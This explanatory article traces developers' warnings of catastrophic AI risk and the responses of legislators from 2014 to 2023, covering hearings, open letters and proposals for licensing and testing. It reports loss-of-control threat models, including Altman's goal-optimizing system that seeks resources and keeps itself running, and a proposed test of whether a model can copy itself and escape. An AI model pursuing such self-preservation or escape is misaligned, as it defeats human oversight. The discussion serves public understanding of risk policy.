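# Warnings of catastrophic AI risk from leading developers, and how legislators have responded

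## What developers warn of, and the first warnings (2014 to 2022)

Since 2014, several of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have warned publicly that the technology could kill people on a mass scale, escape human control or cause human extinction. They have done so in blog posts, speeches, open letters and testimony to legislatures, and some have asked governments to regulate the industry. Legislators moved more slowly. The US Congress held its first hearing devoted to AI in 2016 and enacted a broad AI statute at the start of 2021, but neither imposed a safety duty on the companies. The first laws to do that, in the European Union, California and New York, date from 2024 and 2025.

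A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models. *Catastrophic risk* means the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control. Each statute sets its own threshold for it.

### The speakers and the dissenters

Five names come up most often. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 and later became its chief executive. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before leaving, and in 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, which grew out of the London laboratory he started in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's AI division in 2024. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI with Altman, broke with it, and launched a rival, xAI,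 in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he presented xAI partly as a way to prevent human extinction.

The industry has never been unanimous. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a short statement on extinction risk in 2023, but no leader of Meta did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time and a pioneer of the neural networks on which modern AI runs. He has argued that present systems lack a basic grasp of the physical world, and that being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate. A legislator who doubted the warnings could therefore cite an authority as eminent as the people giving them. Other critics say the warnings serve the companies' commercial interests.

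### Misuse, loss of control and extinction

The warnings describe three dangers that often turn up in a single sentence, although they call for different laws.

*Misuse* means deliberately using an AI system to do great harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or to break into the computers that run a power grid. In his 2015 essay *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman pictured malevolent people using AI to "wreak havoc on worldwide financial markets or air traffic control systems". Rules against misuse can borrow measures from the rules for other dangerous technologies, such as tests of what a system can do, limits on who may use it, and security against theft.

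*Loss of control* does not require anyone to intend harm. Altman called it the "accident" case and explained the reasoning in a companion essay, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He wrote that most AI development involves a "fitness function", a quantity that the program tries to optimize. Programs often score well in ways their designers did not predict. For almost any goal, it helps to have more resources and to keep running, and humans already use many of those resources. So a system far more capable than people could wipe them out without hostility, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Skeptics such as LeCun dispute that great capability leads to single-minded pursuit of a goal. They argue that engineers choose the objectives and can build limits into them.

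*Extinction* is an outcome that could result from misuse, as with an engineered pandemic, or from loss of control, as with Altman's indifferent optimizer. Developers have tended to mention extinction when speaking to the public. Fortune quoted Altman as telling an interviewer in early 2023 that "the bad case" is "lights-out for all of us".

A policy that addresses one danger from AI may do nothing about another. At OpenAI's founding in December 2015, an interviewer asked Altman and Musk whether sharing powerful AI widely would also hand it to a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor, and that the bad outcome was a single dominant system that went wrong or that Dr. Evil got hold of, with nothing to counteract it. Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that everyone in the exchange talked about who would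 "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave. If nobody can control such a system, it matters little who has it first.

### Measuring a legislature's response

A legislature can respond to a warning by going any distance along a scale of six steps:

1. *Hearing.* A committee takes testimony. Nothing need follow.
2. *Bill introduced.* One or more members file a text. Most bills in Congress get no further than the committees that receive them.
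3. *Bill passed by a chamber.* The full House, Senate or equivalent votes for it.
4. *Law enacted.* The text completes the process, usually with a president's or governor's signature, or over a veto.
5. *Duty in force.* The date has arrived from which developers must actually do something. This can fall months or years after enactment, and some AI laws place no duty on developers at all.
6. *Penalty imposed.* An authority has punished a developer for a breach.

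The scale ranks measures only by how far they advanced toward becoming law. A law that requires nothing ranks above a strict bill that failed, so the contents of each measure matter as much as its rank.

The scale excludes two common kinds of government action, executive orders and voluntary commitments. An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how agencies use the powers Congress has already given them, sometimes including powers over companies, but it cannot create new powers, and the next president can revoke it. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, which no law enforces and the company can abandon. Either may change how a company behaves for a time, but neither involves a vote by legislators or creates a lasting rule.

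### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Musk was an investor in AI but not yet a developer when he began to warn of its dangers. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he, the actor Ashton Kutcher and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had put $40 million into Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain. In June 2014, Musk told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on the field because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. On August 2 he recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's new book about machines that far exceed human intellect, and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

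Musk's best-known remarks came on October 24, 2014, at a centennial conference held by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's aeronautics department. Answering an audience question, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said, comparing developers to the man in the story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will hold. He added that he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, to keep people from doing something very foolish, but he did not propose a specific agency or rule. Kedmey (2014) used the demon remark in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, and a senator also mentioned the demon two years later.

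People building advanced AI joined in on January 11, 2015, but they asked for less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial", which Galef (2015) announced that day in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signers (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). The signers included all three co-founders of DeepMind and Musk. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when it appeared in print as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the total later passed 8,000. Its central claim was that research on making AI systems robust and beneficial was important, timely and possible to start at once. This was a request to scientists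 and their funders, and a legislature could meet it by funding research.

Altman went much further within weeks. He was then president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and trains start-ups, and had no AI company of his own. He published two essays. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the second to the week of March 6, and VentureBeat's same-day report on it dates the first to a week earlier. Altman opened the first essay by calling superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that self-improving software might make progress look slow and then "go vertical", so it was hard to have a strong opinion on whether SMI was ten years away or a hundred.

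The second essay asks for law. The US government "and all other governments" should regulate the development of SMI, Altman wrote, and in the United States this would take a new agency, because the existing government had lost the technology industry's trust. He made five proposals:

- Regulators should watch for groups anywhere that seem to be training a significant machine intelligence or drawing on the help of one. Companies working on SMI should periodically show regulators what their systems can do, without having to disclose how.
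- Past a certain checkpoint, developers should face safeguards. He suggested computers with no network connection, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside review of parts of the code.
- The first SMI should have operating rules that forbid it to harm humanity and confine it to detecting other SMIs.
- Government should give generous research funding to groups that comply, above all for safety research.
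- Government should work out a longer-term framework for living alongside SMI.

Altman was not very optimistic that the safeguards would stop anything beyond accidental errors, since humans would always be the weak link, and he said that nobody knew how to implement the operating rules. He also addressed an objection that legislators would hear for the next decade, that regulation slows a country down and lets a rival get there first. He answered that American companies had such a lead in talent that a little regulation was unlikely to eliminate it, but this answer becomes weaker as competitors close that lead.

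The essay closes by thanking several readers of the drafts, "especially Dario" (Amodei). Two future heads of rival frontier developers had therefore worked on a proposal for compulsory oversight in 2015, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. But Altman also made the proposal easy to put off by writing that SMI was "probably still decades away" and that people already had very pressing problems.

### Asilomar and the governors

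In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered more than 100 researchers and other thinkers at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, where they wrote 23 principles for beneficial AI. Unlike the 2015 letter, the principles addressed catastrophe directly. The signers agreed that catastrophic and existential risks call for planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact, and that AI designed to improve itself recursively, by producing more capable successors, needs strict safety and control measures. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others as signatories. Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever all signed.

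LeCun also signed the principles. The overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that he was among the signers who doubted that AI posed an existential risk. The principles were broad enough for a skeptic to accept, so a signature was weak evidence that the signer was alarmed. Laboratories that signed also had no legal obligation to follow them.

In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was a rare case in which regulation should come before the harm, because reacting afterwards would be too late. He said government's first job was to learn what the companies were doing. Of the warnings before 2023, this was the clearest request for regulation that a well-known technology executive made in person to officials who could sign bills into law.

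### What Congress did

By then Congress had held one hearing on the subject. On November 30, 2016, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. His office, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, described it as the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI. Cruz's opening statement focused on economic growth and the danger of ceding leadership to China or Russia. The Register (2016) described the session as a grilling on how to keep the United States ahead of its competitors.

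Cruz mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Musk's fear of "summoning the demon" was justified, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016). The witnesses agreed that the technology at the time posed no imminent threat, but that it was already time to start thinking about the dangers. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called AI systems "idiot savants" at best. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had signed the 2015 letter, said that imagining bad outcomes in detail helps people prevent them.

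OpenAI sent Greg Brockman, its co-founder and chief technology officer. His written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, introduced the company, then a nonprofit, as chaired by Altman and Musk. Both men had called for government oversight of AI in the previous two years or so, but Brockman did not call for it in his statement. He asked for more money for basic research, more academics in the field, public contests and measurements of progress, and closer contact between industry and government on "safety, security, and ethics". He warned against sensationalism, reminding senators that advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades". The statement does not mention extinction, loss of control or any rule that a company would have to obey.

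That may have been tact toward people who control research budgets, but the rest of the evidence fits at least as well with the company believing that the danger was real but distant. Brockman told the subcommittee that AI was at the "vacuum-tube level", and Altman, while demanding regulation, had put the danger decades off. Senators who came away with that view had understood the witnesses correctly.

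A year later, on December 12, 2017, members of both parties in both chambers introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*. Another Senate subcommittee held a hearing the same day, printed as the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). The bill's sponsors wanted an "enabling environment" for AI, according to Sen. Todd Young's office in *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to appoint an advisory committee of 19 voting members, six of them from industry, to report to Congress within 540 days. The committee's subjects were to include investment, jobs, education, bias, privacy and legal responsibility.

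The bill defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across the whole range of cognitive, emotional and social behavior, and it lists AGI among the subjects on which the committee would advise. None of the study topics concerns an AGI that escapes control or the use of AI to cause mass casualties, and the bill would have required nothing of developers. Even so, the Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* died in committee, and ProPublica dates the last major action on the House version to May 22, 2018. The Center for AI Safety lists one of the House cosponsors, Ted Lieu of California, among the signers of the 2023 extinction statement.

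Brockman returned to Washington on June 26, 2018, and was more direct in his testimony to two House subcommittees. According to the hearing transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018), he said that the core danger of AGI was its potential to cause rapid change. The danger could come from machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified wrongly, malicious people subverting systems already in use, or an economy growing out of control for its own sake. He said that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase, and that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years. He did not know whether this would be enough to produce AGI, but he said that nobody could confidently rule it out.

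He mainly recommended that policymakers start measuring progress in the field, so that they could plan from forecasts instead of intuition. This was a small request compared with Altman's essay, in which he called for safeguards as well as monitoring.

The members had heard of the larger fear. Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who presided, quoted Musk as calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked whether people might one day lose control of the machines they made. "As farfetched as that sounds," she said, scientists were discussing it. Her constituents had the less existential worries of cybersecurity, privacy, the economy and jobs. She also said that AGI was decades away, and the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, testified that it was unlikely to arrive in full for decades "if at all".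 Brockman was at the same witness table with his doubling times, so the members heard two expert opinions, and the official one gave them no reason to act urgently.

Congress enacted a broad AI law, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, on January 1, 2021, when it overrode President Donald Trump's veto of the annual defense bill that contained it. The Act's first stated purpose, as codified in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), is to ensure "continued United States leadership" in AI research and development. The Act created a ten-year initiative that includes a White House office, an interagency committee, an advisory committee and a network of research institutes. It authorized up to about $6.3 billion for the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and two Commerce Department agencies for fiscal years 2021 to 2025, but Congress has to appropriate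 the money separately.

A few phrases in the Act relate to the developers' warnings. The advisory committee must advise the president on many topics, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence". The Department of Energy may fund research on the safety and control of AI systems. The U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020) gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, two years to develop a "voluntary risk management framework". The Act does not mention catastrophe, extinction or mass casualties, and it does not require any company to test a model, report on one or hold one back. AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, classes it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. The Act reached the fourth step of the scale but, for developers, not the fifth.

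The Act reasonably met the requests in the 2015 letter and Brockman's first testimony for research funding, measurement and contact with government. It did not advance Altman's 2015 proposals or Musk's appeal to the governors.

Congress brought catastrophic risk into federal law through a disaster-planning measure, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it attached to another defense bill. President Joe Biden signed the bill on December 23, 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats that could end human civilization or set it back worldwide, including emerging technologies, pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. It imposed no requirements on AI developers.

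## The letters and testimony of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on March 14, 2023. In just over four months, developers and researchers published two open letters and gave two rounds of Senate testimony about catastrophic risk. Three of the four contained requests that a legislature could have turned into law.

### The pause letter

The first was an open letter dated March 22, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to let outsiders verify the pause. If the laboratories did not act quickly, it said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable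 doubt". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

The signers also wanted lasting measures: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. To support their case, they cited OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had arrived.

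More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March, according to Goudarzi (2023). The institute's page later showed 31,810 signatures. The early list was unreliable. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a report that impostors had signed as Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began verifying each new name.

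Few of the people who could have carried out a pause signed the letter. Musk did, but he had not yet announced xAI. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. Altman gave his reasons in May, when Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked him about the letter at a hearing. He said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He argued that the tests and audits a model had to pass were what mattered, and that a fixed-length pause left open what would happen when it ended.

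Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had signed the letter, but he told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He was less worried about training a model than about releasing one to 100 million people without outside review. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The letter gave no measure, and anyone drafting a law would have to supply one.

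No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. During the six months proposed in the letter, Google said it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and Musk announced xAI. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, although a ban on models more powerful than GPT-4 would probably not have covered it. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5 was consistent with the letter for part of the period, but Altman described it as the company's own schedule and said he saw no reason not to train a new model.

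### Altman's three proposals

The May 16 hearing, before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, was the first time Altman put his case for regulation to Congress in public. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. He then asked each of them for two or three reforms in plain English. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records Altman's answer:

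1. *A licensing agency.* A new federal agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take the license away and would make sure that the holder met safety standards.
2. *Safety standards.* Government would write tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. Altman's example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
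3. *Independent audits.* Experts from outside both the company and the agency would check whether a model met the standards.

Licensing, which would bar anyone from training or releasing a model without a regulator's approval, was the strongest of the three. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licensing in place as the industry approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), not because of what existing models could do.

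Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest method was a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply, though regulators would have to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on a model's abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create novel biological agents. Lawmakers have since mostly chosen compute thresholds, because a developer can count computation before training begins but can discover a model's abilities only by testing it.

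Altman (2023) was more cautious in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He wrote that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements", with incentives for companies to comply. The difference matters because the government could refuse to license a model, whereas under registration it would only learn that the model exists. He also asked for a process to keep the standards up to date, and for international cooperation.

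Several senators liked the idea of an agency. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which require a license to build. Altman agreed with him that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall another time when large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them".

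At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus supported an agency but warned that its rules could shut out small companies while changing little else. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientists. Altman himself warned that regulation could slow American industry until China pulled ahead, and could burden small developers with costs that only a firm like OpenAI could bear.

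The hearing also showed how easily a legislator could misunderstand a warning. Blumenthal read aloud Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have meant "the effect on jobs", and Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not about employment and that Altman had still not said what it was. Pressed again, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction in that answer, although he signed a statement about it two weeks later.

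Congress did not create the agency, and Altman was no longer asking for one when he testified again in 2025.

### One sentence on extinction

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of three leading laboratories, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, according to TechSpot. More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed, according to Goudarzi, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. The Center said it confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so this list deserves more trust than the pause letter's early list.

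The sentence deliberately does not call for a law, an agency or a pause. According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion" and make it common knowledge that many experts shared the concern. The Verge (2023) reported that the organizers had kept the text short so that as many people as possible could accept it. The pause letter had shown that a specific request could deter signatories, since the three laboratory heads who signed the statement in May had not signed the letter in March.

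Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained the statement's purpose in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The statement succeeded in showing that leading developers took the danger seriously. But people could sign it whether they wanted licensing, a treaty, more research or none of these, and it gave senators who agreed with it no bill to vote for.

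A critique published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), asked whether the signers believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, it argued, the executives among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. If not, the danger was less urgent than the war in Ukraine or climate change. The argument is a fair test of sincerity, but it omits the position Altman had described to Hirono, that later systems posed the danger and governments needed time to build an agency before those systems arrived.

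### Amodei's two to three years

Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on July 25, alongside two professors who had also signed the extinction statement, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks of AI by how soon they might arise. Short-term risks, such as bias, privacy and misinformation, were already present or about to be. Long-term risks included an autonomous system that threatened humanity as a whole. He considered these "at least potentially real" but hard to make policy for, and thought it might be best to approach them indirectly by dealing with nearer dangers first. He most wanted the senators to consider the medium term, two to three years away, when people might misuse AI for large-scale destruction, above all through biology.

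The estimate rested on a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the team tested whether AI models could supply it. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, his figures imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. Extrapolating from that trend, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would be able to supply all the missing pieces by 2025 or 2026, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

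A weakness of the extrapolation is that nobody had a formula for predicting skill at a particular step of weapons work from the measurable growth in training inputs. Amodei also described the study publicly only in broad terms and offered senators the details in private, so outside scientists could not check it from his testimony.

He made three requests. The first was to secure the supply chain, from chip-making equipment to finished models, with strict cybersecurity standards for companies like his own. The second was a "testing and auditing regime" that would require new models to pass safety tests during development and again before release. The tests would address national security risks first, but could also cover bias, privacy and a system's ability to escape control. The third was funding for research on measurement, because nobody yet knew how to test these systems well. He suggested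 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee the work.

Amodei did not use the word "license", but a rule that a model must pass official tests before release is close to a licensing requirement. He was also more open than Altman about the downside, writing that rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Companies had just promised the White House that they would do some testing voluntarily, and Amodei said legislation could go further by making the tests mandatory. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes one senator as asking, "Will the Senate actually act?" The Senate did not pass a law requiring such tests in 2023.

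| Document | Request to governments | When a model would be held back |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 22 | Impose a moratorium if laboratories will not pause; create regulators, audits and liability | Before training, if stronger than GPT-4 |
| Altman, May 16 | Create a licensing agency, set safety standards, require independent audits | If above a capability threshold and unlicensed, or if it failed the tests |
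| Extinction statement, May 30 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Not specified |
| Amodei, July 25 | Secure the supply chain, mandate testing and auditing, fund measurement | If it failed tests during development or before release |

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most common objection to these warnings in 2023 was that they drew attention away from damage AI was already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell raised it within days of the pause letter, which had cited in support their 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful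 digital minds" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harms to the people and companies deploying automated systems, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

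In June, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today. The argument goes that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The philosophers found these causal claims weak. Funding for generative AI had grown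 nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group was not wholly disinterested. Still, the claim about self-regulation also fits poorly with the testimony of 2023, in which Altman and Amodei both asked for compulsory rules. A separate objection is that they asked out of self-interest.

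Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

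Each participant joined one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening paragraphs on one topic, which was AI as a threat to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The last experiment combined all three ratings.

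In both experiments that used a five-point scale, the doomsday headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. The best evidence that the headlines distract people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, in which the doomsday group rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

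This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. The review article *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments also leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so hearings on one risk could leave fewer for another, even if individuals can worry about both.

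The May hearing was a small test of whether long-term risks crowd out current ones in institutions, and there the discussion of current risks left little time for long-term ones. Hawley listed the dangers the senators had discussed as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections. Near the end, Marcus said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman said it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, but asked the senators to make time for later ones too.

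Much of what each camp wanted would also have served the other. Outside audits can look for both racial bias and help with weapons, and Amodei's proposed tests covered both. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in TIME that August for addressing the two kinds of risk together (Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). The camps still disagree about priorities. A legislature that focuses on licensing future models may never get to the labor practices that Gebru and her co-authors wanted it to regulate, and experiments on newspaper readers can't settle which should come first.

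### How the forecasts have fared

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took comparable precautions with a product that July. Two leading developers had therefore concluded, at about the time he named, that the danger was close enough to require new defenses. This supports his timing but does not show that a model could supply every missing step. His forecast also assumed that guardrails would be missing, and developers did add some, so it cannot be judged simply right or wrong.

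At the same hearing, Bengio (2023) reported in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would match humans' broad mental competence, a milestone they had once thought decades or even centuries away. LeCun's inclusion suggests that he disagreed with the other two more about the danger of AI than about the pace of progress.

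Marcus, the skeptic at the May hearing, guessed that AGI might take 50 years. He expected that in 20 years people would laugh at how poorly the systems of 2023 planned and reasoned. AI improved much sooner than that, and by late 2026 it was finishing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Marcus also said that self-improving AI "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20". In November 2026, three and a half years later, the independent evaluator METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research.

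## What Washington did in 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration responded first, by obtaining promises from the companies. On July 21, 2023, four days before Amodei testified, President Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. The fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments, three of which bear directly on catastrophic risk. The companies would test systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They would share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would also guard their unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

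The companies promised to run tests, but the fact sheet lists no test result that would stop a release. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The administration intended the promises as a stopgap. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the promises, set them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Officials said that an executive order was coming and that they would pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order in October, but Congress never passed the legislation.

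### A licensing plan without a bill

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman and Amodei, took up the idea of licensing. In early September 2023 they published a legislative framework that called for an independent body to license AI developers, legal liability for harm, limits on exports to adversaries, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Licensed companies would have had to manage their risks and submit to audits, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Alongside licensing, the framework included the lawsuits that Hawley had preferred in May.

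No other members of Congress came as close that year to what Altman had requested. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) quoted Blumenthal as calling their framework the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections". He hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted press reports that a bill would follow. The two senators returned to the subject later, but they did not introduce a bill before that Congress ended in January 2025, so their plan did not reach the second step of the scale.

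### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, had more power than anyone to bring an AI bill to a vote. He said that traditional committee hearings were not enough for AI. He and three other senators, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts between September 13 and December 6, 2023.

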